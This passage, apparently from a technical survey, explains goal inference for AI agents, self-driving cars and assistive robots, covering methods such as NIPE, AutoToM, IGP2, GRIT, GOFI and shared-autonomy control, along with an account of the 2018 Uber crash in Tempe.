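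Across 18 scenarios, the correlation with people's average ratings was 0.93 for NIPE, 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5. Since NIPE used GPT-3.5, most of its agreement with people clearly came from the planner. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because NIPE's translator was given two or three worked examples and the models that answered directly were given none. Ying and colleagues also excluded six of the 46 participants because those six mostly disagreed with the majority.

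NIPE's designers had decided in advance that the goal was the only unknown. AutoToM, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model to choose the unknowns as well. It starts with the fewest mental states that could answer the question and considers only the latest moment. The language model suggests possible values for each unknown and estimates the probabilities that Bayes' rule combines. If the answer is too uncertain, the program adds another unknown or an earlier moment, as long as this improves

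U = −H − α × (number of mental states)

H is the entropy of the answer, which is higher when the answer is less certain, and α is the penalty for each extra mental state.

This formula rewards certainty, but adding a false belief that the agent doesn't have could make the answer both more certain and wrong. AutoToM still answered 75.5% of questions correctly on MMToM-QA, a test with visual and written information about behaviour, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4o, the language model it used. Hand-specified models scored 79.8%. AutoToM can give inaccurate likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar, and it sometimes fails to add a relevant mental state.

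ROTE, the method in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), uses no planner. A language model writes short programs that could describe the agent's behaviour, and sequential Monte Carlo weights them by how well they predict its actions. At each step, a program's predicted action gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions split ε evenly. With five possible actions and ε = 0.1, one wrong prediction makes a program 36 times less probable relative to one that predicted correctly. ROTE suits agents that follow a routine, such as a guard on patrol, whose movements may not be an efficient route to any goal. A language model can also score actions directly by the probability it assigns them, as in a baseline in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025).

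*Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues, 2026) combines a neural network with logical rules instead of using Bayes' rule. The network infers a person's goal from the first part of an activity and predicts the rest, while the rules block predictions that could not belong to the inferred goal. The predicted behaviour satisfied all the rules in 96.8% of cases, compared with 88.1% for the best baseline. However, the actual behaviour in the data satisfied them all in only 73.9% of cases, so obeying the rules is a poor measure of accuracy. The method also predicted actions more accurately than the strongest baseline, and its lead grew from 1.7 percentage points for the next action to 7.3 for the third, counting a prediction as correct if the true action was among the method's top five guesses.

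### Choosing between the approaches

A planner needs a map, a list of possible actions and their costs, but it can work without recordings of movement. The network by Doering and colleagues needs thousands of journeys labelled with the walker's beliefs and preferences, and real recordings have no such labels. Rabinowitz and colleagues also needed belief labels to train a version of ToMnet to output beliefs. They took the labels from the simulated agents, but they doubt that this would work at scale. A language model needs no new training data, but a person or program has to turn the movement into text first.

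A planner can handle a moved wall once its map is updated. ToMnet also handled new arrangements of walls, because its training mazes were all different. The network by Doering and colleagues has one output for each of its 24 places, so adding a café would mean changing the network and training it again. Language models can do poorly when a new rule contradicts common sense. In some of the game-show scenarios, a key opened only doors of a different colour. In these scenarios, GPT-4's ratings had almost no correlation with people's, and GPT-3.5's were negatively correlated with them. NIPE included the rule in its code, and its ratings still agreed with people's.

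A trained network's probabilities are more trustworthy when its training data closely match the agents it observes. In a simple test with agents that moved at random, ToMnet's predictions came close to the exact Bayesian answer for the kind of agent it had trained on, and were worse for other kinds. A Bayesian observer with the wrong prior has the same weakness. Gusmão and colleagues found further weaknesses in language models, which were overconfident when they had seen few actions. GPT-4o also tended to favour the first goal on the list, although the order of the list makes no difference to Bayes' rule. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM's confidence resembles that of people, but people can be overconfident too.

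Amortised inference should be fast, but an explicit model can also be fast if it calculates distances in advance, as the program by Yin and colleagues does. Networks have a clearer advantage when planning is slow, as in puzzles with keys or whenever the agent's beliefs are uncertain. The language models in the 2026 tests took at least several seconds per answer, long enough for a pedestrian to cross a room.

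An inverse planner's answer can be explained by the effort each goal would take. For example, Alice probably doesn't want the silver trophy, because she would have to walk back for it. Language models give more fluent reasons, but those reasons may be unrelated to the answer. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation for its scores was that none of the candidate goals mentioned a certain block, when several did. NIPE can mistranslate the original text, but its map and rules are written in code, so a person can check them against the text and correct a misplaced door.

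## How is goal inference used in driving?

In driving, a goal is usually something nearby, such as a roundabout exit, a lane, a parking place or, for a pedestrian, the far kerb. A self-driving car at a junction mostly needs to know which way another car will turn, not the driver's final destination. Once the other car has left the junction, the self-driving car needs a new list of possible goals for it.

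A detailed map keeps the list of possible goals short. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) generates the list by starting from a vehicle's current lane and following every connection to other lanes until it finds the nearest junction exits, roundabout exits or visible lane ends. A car approaching a crossroads might have three possible goals, whereas a person in an open square could be heading almost anywhere. But a lane map alone doesn't include every goal, because a driver who pulls over to drop off a passenger is heading for a place that isn't at the end of any lane.

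### IGP2, from the map to the car's own plan

Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, describe a complete system called IGP2, developed at the British company Five AI and the universities of Edinburgh and Oxford. It works as follows:

1. It lists possible goals for each nearby vehicle, using the visible ends of its road and of connecting roads. If a car stops in traffic, the program can add a "stopping goal" at that spot, because the driver may be leaving a gap for someone.
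2. It takes the vehicle's current manoeuvre from a separate detector. The possible manoeuvres are following a lane, changing lanes, turning, giving way and stopping.
3. For each goal, a route-finding algorithm called A* looks for the fastest sequence of manoeuvres from the place where the vehicle first came into view, and another from where it is now. The program then smooths the speeds so that a real car could follow them.
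4. It gives each complete trajectory a reward, which is higher for a short driving time, smooth acceleration, gentle curves and a safe distance from the car in front.
5. It compares the reward for the observed path plus its best continuation with the reward for the best plan from the start, and turns the difference into a probability for each goal.
6. It predicts up to two trajectories to each goal and gives the better one a higher probability.

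The likelihood is the same detour weight as before, with β set to 1, but computed from time and comfort instead of distance. Suppose the car ahead moves into the right-hand lane shortly before an exit on that side. Suppose also that the lane change lowers the reward by 1.5 units for a driver who is going straight on and doesn't affect it for one who is leaving. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the car will leave rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

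The car's planner then uses these probabilities in a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates sequences of actions. At the start of each simulation, the planner draws a manoeuvre, a goal and a trajectory for every other vehicle according to their probabilities. It runs 30 simulations, chooses the manoeuvre with the best estimated result for its own car, and repeats this once a second. A goal with a probability of 0.2 therefore affects about six of the 30 simulations, so the planner still takes it into account.

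Albrecht and colleagues tested IGP2 in four simulated scenarios, with 100 variations of each. In the first, a car ahead changes lanes before an exit. In the second, a car waits for an oncoming car to pass before turning, which gives IGP2 time to enter the road. In the third, a car on a roundabout moves to the outside lane and slows down to leave. In the fourth, a car stops short of a queue at a traffic light and leaves a gap. The table shows average driving times in seconds.

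| Method | Lane change | Junction | Roundabout | Gap in a queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGP2 | 5.97 | 7.24 | 8.54 | 10.83 |
| IGP2, likeliest goal only | 5.99 | 7.23 | 8.36 | 10.40 |
| Others keep a constant speed | 6.04 | 9.80 | 10.49 | 12.83 |
| Always waits for priority traffic | 6.01 | 12.89 | 10.90 | 16.78 |

The constant-speed version uses the same planner without inferring goals, so it is the fairest baseline for judging goal inference, which saved about two seconds in three of the scenarios and almost nothing in the first. IGP2 also completed ten routes in each of two simulated towns, with much shorter driving times than the version that always waits.

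Planning for only the most likely goal was slightly faster still in two scenarios, but riskier. When Albrecht and colleagues made the other car slow down and then suddenly drive straight on, this version had collisions in 2–3% of runs, while the full version had none. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* reports a similar problem at a simulated intersection. A planner that used a single best estimate of the other driver's objective made overconfident, aggressive moves, and both cars sometimes entered the intersection at once and had to brake.

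These tests were favourable to IGP2 because the simulated drivers chose from the same set of manoeuvres that IGP2 uses to explain their behaviour, and the simulated manoeuvre detector always gave the correct manoeuvre a probability of 0.9. IGP2 also uses the same reward function for every driver. Wang and colleagues describe methods that learn the weights in such a function from recorded driving and can adjust them to individual styles, which would help with a driver who habitually brakes late.

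### Learned trees in place of the planner

IGP2 did less well on real traffic. *GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) tested it on drone recordings of three junctions and a roundabout in Germany. Its planner sometimes found no way to reach the vehicle's true goal, so IGP2 gave that goal a probability of zero. This happened in about 1% of samples at two of the sites, but in 7% and 10% at the others. IGP2 was also the only method tested that was too slow to run in real time.

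GRIT keeps Bayes' rule but replaces the planner with decision trees learned from recordings. A tree is a series of checks, such as whether the car is in the correct lane for a goal, how fast it is going and how far away the nearest oncoming vehicle is. The score for a goal starts at 0.5, and each check multiplies it by a weight that depends on the result. For example, if the goal is going straight on and the car is in the correct lane, the weight is 1.97. If the car is also pointing slightly to the left, the score is multiplied by another 0.30, which brings it to about 0.29.

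GRIT uses this score in place of the likelihood. The score is the rate at which cars with the goal reach that point in the tree, divided by the sum of that rate and the rate for cars without the goal. The ratio of two goals' scores can equal the ratio of their true likelihoods when there are only two possible goals, but it is only an approximation when there are more.

The most accurate method overall was an LSTM, a neural network for sequences that outputs goal probabilities directly. GRIT roughly matched it at two sites and was slightly behind at the other two. The argument for GRIT is that engineers can prove properties of it. Brewitt and colleagues translated its trees into logical formulas and used a solver to search for any input that would break a stated rule. One rule, which held for 43 of the 47 trees, was that being in the correct lane for a goal should never lower that goal's likelihood,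 other things being equal. Another, which held for 44, was that being stopped with an oncoming vehicle in the way should never count against the goal of turning across that vehicle's lane.

A failed proof can also be informative. In one case the solver found, a car is standing in the lane for going straight on, 78 metres from that goal, and GRIT assigns a probability of 0.80 to a left turn. Brewitt and colleagues consider this reasonable because the car is slow and angled to the left. But the angle is less than two degrees, and a stationary vehicle 33 metres ahead might explain why the car has stopped. People still have to decide whether such cases are acceptable.

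GRIT needs a separate set of trees for each site and assumes a clear view of all nearby traffic. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* presents its successor, OGRIT, which has one tree for each type of goal, such as leaving a roundabout, and can reuse that tree at other sites. OGRIT has inputs that record when something is hidden. If a building blocks the view of the oncoming lane, the tree skips any check on oncoming vehicles instead of assuming that there are none. An inference took 26 milliseconds, compared with 4.9 for GRIT. OGRIT was more accurate than GRIT at all four sites and more accurate than IGP2 at three, but the LSTM was the most accurate overall. In a test on a roundabout from a different set of recordings, the trees used only one input, the angle between the car's heading and the goal. The paper also suggests reporting the goal as "unknown" when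 every candidate has a low likelihood, but does not test this.

Five AI also continued to develop IGP2. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) describes Flash, which combines inverse planning with components learned from data. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) adds a program that explains IGP2's driving decisions.

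### Objects that only the other driver can see

OGRIT allows for gaps in its view but doesn't infer what is in them. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hanna, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) extends IGP2 to infer this. The extended program, GOFI, treats other drivers' behaviour as evidence about hidden objects, much as people did in the food-cart experiment.

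Suppose a car stops at a junction, and a building hides the road beyond it. The driver might want to turn across an oncoming car that only they can see. A program that ignores this possibility may conclude that the driver has stopped to let someone in, and pull out into the path of the hidden car. GOFI therefore calculates

P(G, z | path) ∝ P(path | G, z) × P(G) × P(z)

where z says which hidden objects are present. To get the likelihoods, it plans the best trajectories for every combination of goal and hidden objects.

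For example, suppose that turning and going straight on are equally likely goals, and that the prior probability of a hidden oncoming vehicle is 0.1, the value used in the tests. Stopping reduces the reward by three units unless the driver is turning and has to wait for an oncoming car. With β = 1, seeing the car stop raises the probability of a hidden vehicle from 0.10 to 0.54 and the probability of a turn from 0.50 to 0.74. If the program ignored hidden vehicles, the stop would be equally unlikely under both goals, and the probability of a turn would stay at 0.50.

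Hanna and colleagues simulated four such situations, including a pedestrian crossing in front of a car that blocks the view and a broken-down vehicle that another car swerves around. GOFI had fewer collisions than the version that inferred only goals, which in one scenario assigned a high probability to the wrong goal. It also had fewer collisions than a version that planned for only the most likely combination of goal and hidden objects. In further tests of three scenarios where the hidden object eventually came into view, GOFI avoided every collision, while the goal-only version sometimes detected the object too late, partly because the planner ran only once a second.

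In two tests without hidden objects, GOFI gave the true goal a slightly lower probability than the program that never considered them. It also needs two plans for every combination of goal and hidden objects. With three goals and five places where a vehicle might be hidden, that makes 192 plans for each observed car. The tests had at most one hidden object, in a place specified in advance, so they don't show how well the method would work in heavy traffic.

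### The 2018 crash in Tempe

A test car operated by Uber also used goals to predict movement, but it assigned them by a fixed rule. On the evening of 18 March 2018, it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the software predicted how detected objects would move.

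The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then used the typical goal of that class and the object's previous positions to generate possible paths. It generally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary.

Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. The table shows what this meant for Herzberg, whom the car's sensors detected 5.6 seconds before the impact.

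| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or other, changing several times | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
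| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

She was crossing the road the whole time, but the software discarded the evidence of this each time it changed her class. A simple projection of her movement, with no assumed goal, would have pointed across the road. With only a few tenths of a second of history, the software instead predicted that she would move along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would.

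According to the NTSB report, the software gave pedestrians no explicit goal when they were away from a crosswalk. It might still predict a crossing from a person's speed and direction, provided that it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. Elsewhere, the report states that the design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so even this fallback did not apply. The crash is therefore stronger evidence of harm from discarding her movement history than of harm from the missing pedestrian goal, though both were weaknesses in the design.

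Failures outside the prediction software also contributed. When the car detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, it held back its brakes for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because it was concerned about false alarms. The car was still travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. Uber's system also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving. In simulations by Volvo that assumed perfect sensors, this braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the system while distracted by a phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

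Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when its class changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### What trained networks predict

Most traffic prediction now uses trained neural networks. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) says that the leading models are mostly Transformers, the type of network behind language models. In traffic prediction, they relate the movements of several road users to one another and to the road layout. Many start from a fixed set of anchors, such as typical end points, then choose among them and fill in the paths. These networks learn their probabilities directly from recordings, without using Bayes' rule, although choosing an end point resembles inferring a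 goal.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes recorded traffic and a benchmark for comparing such networks. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* describes a task in which a program gets a map and one second of movement, and must predict the joint positions of two interacting road users over the next eight seconds. Waymo's *Challenges* says there is no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards are still open.

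Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel ModeSeq*, describe the network that won the 2025 competition. It does without anchors, because with 64 anchors for each road user there would be 4,096 combinations for two of them. Instead, it outputs six joint predictions, each with a confidence score. These were the top results:

| Network | Soft mAP (higher is better) | Miss rate | Final position error |
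|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel ModeSeq | 0.298 | 37.8% | 1.69 m |
| IMPACT | 0.272 | 43.2% | 2.27 m |
| BeTop | 0.257 | 43.8% | 2.28 m |
| RetroMotion | 0.256 | 43.5% | 2.09 m |

Soft mAP, the main score, is higher when a network gives high confidence to predictions that turn out to be close. The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the six predictions was close enough to count as correct. Even the winner missed more than a third of the time, though it had only one second of motion from which to predict the next eight. The position error counts only the best of the six predictions, so a network can do well on it while giving most of its confidence to a wrong one.

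The large public datasets also present easier conditions than the road does. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* notes that they generally rely on extensive processing after the recording to remove detection and tracking errors. A moving car doesn't have time for this. The Tempe software, which repeatedly changed its classification of what it was detecting, is an extreme example of such errors.

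A vehicle's track leaves out some of the best evidence of the driver's goal, such as an indicator light. *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gives camera images to a language model and asks it about each vehicle's type, signals and intentions, including whether it will turn or stop in the next three seconds. The answers supplement an existing prediction network. GOFI could also use indicators, by giving a higher prior to goals that require the signalled turn. Hanna and colleagues point out that this prior should stay below 1, because drivers sometimes signal by accident.

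Waymo has described its system only in outline. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025), one network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light), and another interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle by the road. Both feed into a "World Decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A separate onboard program then checks these trajectories. A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) also shows a single generative decoder producing both the car's actions and its predictions about others. Neither source mentions a list of candidate goals or a calculation with Bayes' rule. Waymo reports more than a tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, but this figure is for the whole system, so it doesn't measure how good the predictions are.

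### A learned model inside Bayes' rule

Trained networks can also supply the model of movement in a Bayesian method. Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, use a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic examples of what it has learned, in this case paths to a given goal. After each observation, the program does the following for every candidate goal:

1. It takes its previous estimate of the complete path and adds some noise.
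2. The network removes the noise in steps, while a correction pulls the path towards the observed positions.
3. The program measures how well several of the resulting paths fit the observations and averages the results. Bayes' rule then turns the averages for all the goals into probabilities.

The method is Bayesian in form, but its likelihoods are approximate. The program has already adjusted the paths towards the observations, so the paths fit them better than typical paths to that goal would. Unlike nested inference, WoRD doesn't correct for this.

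Anschel and Keren tested WoRD on vehicles at three roundabouts and pedestrians at four intersections, always at a site that was not in the network's training data. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first, averaged over the whole movement.

| Method | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| WoRD | 71.3% | 65.7% |
| Trained classifier | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| Particle filter | 62.7% | 54.2% |
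| Kalman filters, one per goal | 53.1% | 31.4% |
| Distance and heading only | 32.8% | 27.4% |

Cars on a roundabout follow the same arc until they leave it, so no observer could always predict the right exit. A good observer should treat several exits as possible until the car begins to turn off. Anschel and Keren report that WoRD does this much better than the classifier, assigning high confidence to a wrong exit 14.1% of the time, compared with 48.4% for the classifier.

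But these confidence figures can't be correct as defined. The classifier ranked the true exit first 63.4% of the time, so it can't have been confidently wrong more than 36.6% of the time. WoRD's figures also conflict with each other. If it gave a wrong exit a probability of at least 0.92 in 14.1% of moments, it gave the true exit at most 0.08 in those moments. The true exit's average probability in the worst 10% of moments should then be at most 0.08, but the reported average is 0.34. The accuracy figures don't have this problem, so they are better evidence for the method.

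### Pedestrians at the kerb and cameras at the roadside

Drivers mostly want to know whether a pedestrian will step into the road. An observer can treat this as a choice between two goals, the far kerb and somewhere on the near side. The person's path is often the same for both until the last moment. For example, somebody who walks to the kerb and stops could be waiting for a gap in the traffic or for a taxi. A likelihood based only on the path then hardly favours either goal, so the inference depends mostly on the prior. A bus stop beside the person should lower the probability of crossing, and a crosswalk should raise it.

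WoRD's test with pedestrians was to predict which exit of an intersection a walking person would take, so its 65.7% result doesn't measure how well it would predict that a waiting person is about to cross. The classifier it outperformed isn't Bayesian. GOFI is Bayesian and covers a related case, inferring from another car's slowing that someone may be crossing out of sight.

GRIT and WoRD use drone recordings, which are closer to the view from a camera on a tall mast than to the view from a car. A system with a fixed roadside camera could also learn how often vehicles take each exit at different times of day, which would give it a better prior than a passing car has. GRIT's need for separate trees at each site would matter much less for such a system, because it would watch only one site. But neither Brewitt and colleagues nor Anschel and Keren tested a roadside installation.

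A roadside system would also have to send its information to cars, over links that engineers call V2X ("vehicle-to-everything"). *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* examines how errors in sensing and in these links affect trajectory prediction. The leading predictors it describes are trained networks, not Bayesian observers. If the roadside system sent a probability for each exit rather than a single predicted path, a car's planner could allow for several possibilities, as IGP2's does.

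## How do robots use the inferred goals of people?

Self-driving cars infer other people's goals mainly to avoid hitting them. Robots in homes and workshops also have to avoid people, but many are there to help them as well. How sure a robot needs to be of a person's goal depends on what the robot is about to do. A robot that gives way to someone who turns out to be going elsewhere loses a few seconds, but if it grabs the wrong cup, the person has to stop and undo the mistake.

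### Keeping out of the way

A robot can forecast where a person will walk if it has a probability for each of the person's possible destinations. Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, made such forecasts with the maximum-entropy model that Ziebart had earlier applied to drivers, and learned its cost function from recorded walks. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, describes the pedestrian data as weeks of indoor movement. The robot can also get a prior over goals from how often people go to each place in such recordings.

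The model learns costs for features of the surroundings, such as closeness to a table, rather than for particular spots on the floor. If someone moves the table, the model predicts new routes around it. It can also make predictions for a room with no recorded walks.

As on the grid, the robot averages the forecasts for the goals, weighting each by that goal's posterior probability. It then plans its own route using a map of penalties that change from moment to moment and are higher for squares where it expects people to be.

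Suppose a robot infers that a woman in a staff kitchen is going to the fridge with a probability of 0.7 and to the exit with a probability of 0.3. If she is going to the fridge, there is an even chance that she will be passing the sink in three seconds, so the robot estimates a probability of 0.35 that she will be there then. If its designers consider blocking someone as bad as a 20-second delay, driving past the sink at that moment is as bad, on average, as a seven-second delay. The robot should therefore prefer a five-second detour to driving past, but not a ten-second one. Waiting three seconds until she has passed is better than any of these.

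By choosing how heavily to penalize blocking people, the designer can balance the robot's travel time against disruption to pedestrians. Ziebart and colleagues report a measured improvement from their approach.

Forecasts like these ignore how people react to the robot. Silva and Fraichard point out that a robot that first predicts people's movements and then plans around them always yields, whereas two people who meet in a corridor usually each step aside a little. In a dense crowd, such a robot may stop because it predicts that people will fill every gap, even though they would have made room for it.

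A Caltech thesis by Trautman found that this problem has little to do with the individual predictions or their uncertainty, so more accurate forecasts of each person wouldn't solve it. Trautman's model assigns a joint probability to the paths of the robot and the people around it, and favours combinations in which they make room for one another. An extended version allows each person several possible goals. Trautman tested these models in 488 runs through a campus dining hall at its busiest times, and a planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more often. A robot could therefore know which table a student is walking to and still misjudge the student's path, because the path depends partly on what the robot does.

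### Helping before the goal is certain

Some people steer a robot arm with a joystick, for example because they can't use their own arms. This is slow because joysticks are imprecise and control fewer directions of movement than the arm has. In shared control, also called shared autonomy, a program adds its own corrections to the user's commands. To choose these corrections, it has to infer which object the user wants to pick up.

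Many earlier systems predicted which object the user most likely wanted, then blended the user's commands with an automatic movement towards it. The automatic movement got more weight as confidence in the prediction rose. On a crowded table, confidence may stay low until the hand has almost reached the object, so the user still controls most of the movement.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, drop the requirement to settle on one object. Their program chooses the robot action a with the lowest expected cost over all the goals:

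expected cost of a = Σ P(G | user's commands) × Q(x, a, u, G)

Here x is the position of the arm and u is the user's current command. Q is the cost of taking action a now plus the remaining cost of reaching G.

Suppose two cups stand 40 centimetres ahead of the robot's hand, one 30 centimetres to the left and the other the same distance to the right. Moving forward brings the hand closer to both, so the program can help before it can tell which cup the user wants. If the cost function is proportional to distance, the best push is the average of the directions to the two cups, weighted by their probabilities. With even odds, it points straight ahead and is 80% as strong as the push for a known goal. If the probability of the right-hand cup rises to 0.75, the forward part stays the same and the push gains a rightward part, 30% as strong as the push for a known goal. When the hand is exactly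 halfway between the cups, the two directions cancel out at even odds, so the program doesn't push and the user chooses the direction.

On the grid, averaging the agent's possible future positions gave a position on neither route. Averaging costs avoids this mistake if the costs are accurate, because a forward movement has a low expected cost only if it helps with both cups. If a vase stood between the cups, Q would have to include the risk of hitting it. The cost function in Javdani and colleagues' experiment depended only on distance, and they suggest that adding collision avoidance might improve the results.

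This is again a POMDP, but now the robot has incomplete information, because it can observe the arm and the table but not the user's goal. Javdani and colleagues avoid solving the full problem by assuming that the program will learn the true goal immediately after its next action, an approximation known as hindsight optimisation. As a result, the program never moves the arm just to test how the user reacts. They consider this reasonable because the user keeps giving commands anyway and would probably find deliberate tests annoying. The program also calculates the remaining cost as if the robot will finish the task alone. A further term penalises departures from the user's command, so the program in effect adds to that command instead of replacing it.

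The goal inference has one unusual feature. Several of the methods described earlier need only the agent's starting position and its present one. That shortcut is dangerous here because the robot causes part of the movement. Suppose the hand is halfway between a cup and a canteen, and the program gives the cup a probability of 0.6. It moves the hand five centimetres towards the cup while the user does nothing. By the detour weight, with β at 0.1 per centimetre, the probability of the cup rises to 0.80, and after another five centimetres to 0.92. The program would have convinced itself with its own movement. Javdani and colleagues therefore calculate the likelihood from the user's commands alone:

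P(commands | G) = Π P(uₜ | xₜ, G)

where the product runs over the moments so far. Each factor is the probability that someone who wants G would give that command with the arm in that position.

People can pick up an object in many ways. In one of the paper's examples, a ball has 16 possible grasps. The program treats these as targets within a single goal, so the ball doesn't get a higher prior just because there are many ways to hold it, unlike the meeting room that a designer lists as a separate goal for each door. To help with the ball, the program uses the grasp with the lowest remaining cost. In theory, the program predicts the goal by adding up the probabilities of all the grasps, but in the experiment Javdani and colleagues simplified this by using only the best grasp.

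Ten people tried the program on a real robot arm. All had experience in robotics, but none had used this system. They picked up a canteen, a block and a glass with the new program and with a blending system based on earlier work by Anca Dragan and Srinivasa. Both programs inferred the goal in the same way. With the new program, people finished significantly faster and gave significantly less input.

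Participants didn't like the new program any better than blending. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement with a statement about wanting to use the system was 4.1 for the new program and 4.9 for blending. When they were asked to choose between the two on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new program), with 4 meaning no preference, the average was 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant, but both favored blending. Participants also reported feeling more in control with blending. One had learned to work slightly faster with the new program but disliked feeling that it had a mind of its own.

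The recorded commands suggest a reason. Some people who preferred the new program let it do most of the moving and only nudged it towards the right object. One of them never used one direction of control, because the program always moved the hand that way by itself. Some who preferred blending often gave commands that opposed the program's movements. Javdani and colleagues calculated what the program would have done for one of these users if it had known the true goal, and found that the user's commands would sometimes still have opposed it. Better goal inference wouldn't have helped this person, because the program's way of reaching for the object differed from theirs.

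The study was small, and it didn't cleanly compare planning for several goals with planning for one. The blending system measured its confidence by the distance to the nearest target and gave no help until the hand was fairly close, so some of the time people saved could have come from getting help earlier. The program also assumes that users steer as if they had no assistance, which was false for those who learned to let it do most of the moving.

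Other results also support planning over the whole set of goals. Javdani and colleagues cite a pedestrian-avoidance system by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues that did better when it considered all of a pedestrian's possible goals than when it used only the most likely one. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) extends Javdani and colleagues' method to people and robots who work on a task together. The extended method led to faster completion, less waiting by the user and fewer collisions between user and robot than methods that predict one goal and then act on it.

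### Combining actions with instructions

People who work together also talk, and they leave out whatever they expect their actions to make clear. A robot that hears an instruction can use it as a second kind of evidence:

P(G | actions, words) ∝ P(words | actions, G) × P(actions | G) × P(G)

For example, a woman in a maze asks a robot for "the key" when a red key and a blue key are on the floor. If she would use the same words for either, they don't help the robot choose. But if her route is nine times as probable for someone going to the blue door as for someone going to the red one, the robot can give the blue key a probability of 0.9. From her route alone, the robot might have inferred the right door without realising that she wanted help.

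*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a program built on this principle. The program assumes that the person has a joint plan for both partners and that the person's instructions convey the assistant's part. It works out a joint plan for each possible goal, and a language model estimates how probable the instruction would be if the person had that plan. The assistant then acts to minimise expected cost over the goals, much like the robot arm. In simulated mazes and households, it was more accurate and more helpful than a language model that followed instructions literally, and than inverse planning from only one kind of evidence. It was not tested on a physical robot, which would also have to cope with misheard words and dropped objects.

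Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, used a real robot arm. In their task, taken from the board game La Boca, a person and the robot sit on opposite sides of a small grid and build a structure out of nine coloured pieces. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and the structure has to match both pictures.

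An inverse planner would need to solve a difficult building problem for every picture the person might have. Mangalindan and colleagues let a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, stand in for the planner:

1. For each possible picture, the model suggests moves that a person with that picture might make.
2. It compares these with the moves the person has actually made and scores how well they match.
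3. The program uses the scores as approximate likelihoods in Bayes' rule.
4. The model plans the robot's next move from the resulting probabilities and from anything the person has said.
5. An ordinary program checks that the move is physically possible and, if it isn't, tells the model why.

Five graduate students each worked with this system, a version without goal inference, and a policy that had learned the game through reinforcement learning. The policy had practised only with a simulated partner trained the same way.

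| Robot's program | Average steps | Structures completed | Average trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Trained policy | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

The average trust score before the experiment was 68.6. The four people who didn't finish with the trained policy gave up in frustration after 8 to 14 steps, so the policy's average of 10.2 steps comes mostly from abandoned attempts.

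With five participants, a difference of 1.2 steps between the two language-model versions could easily be due to chance. The average probability of the person's true picture rose after each update, which is some direct evidence that the inference worked. But the program had only four pictures to choose from and updated its probabilities only twice per game. People could also talk to the robot in both versions, which gave them another way to reveal what they were building.

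In simulations, two copies of the trained approach completed all ten games together, in an average of five steps. When one copy played with the language model, they completed none. Two language models completed six games out of ten, although people playing with a language model had succeeded every time. The people probably did a good share of the coordinating themselves.

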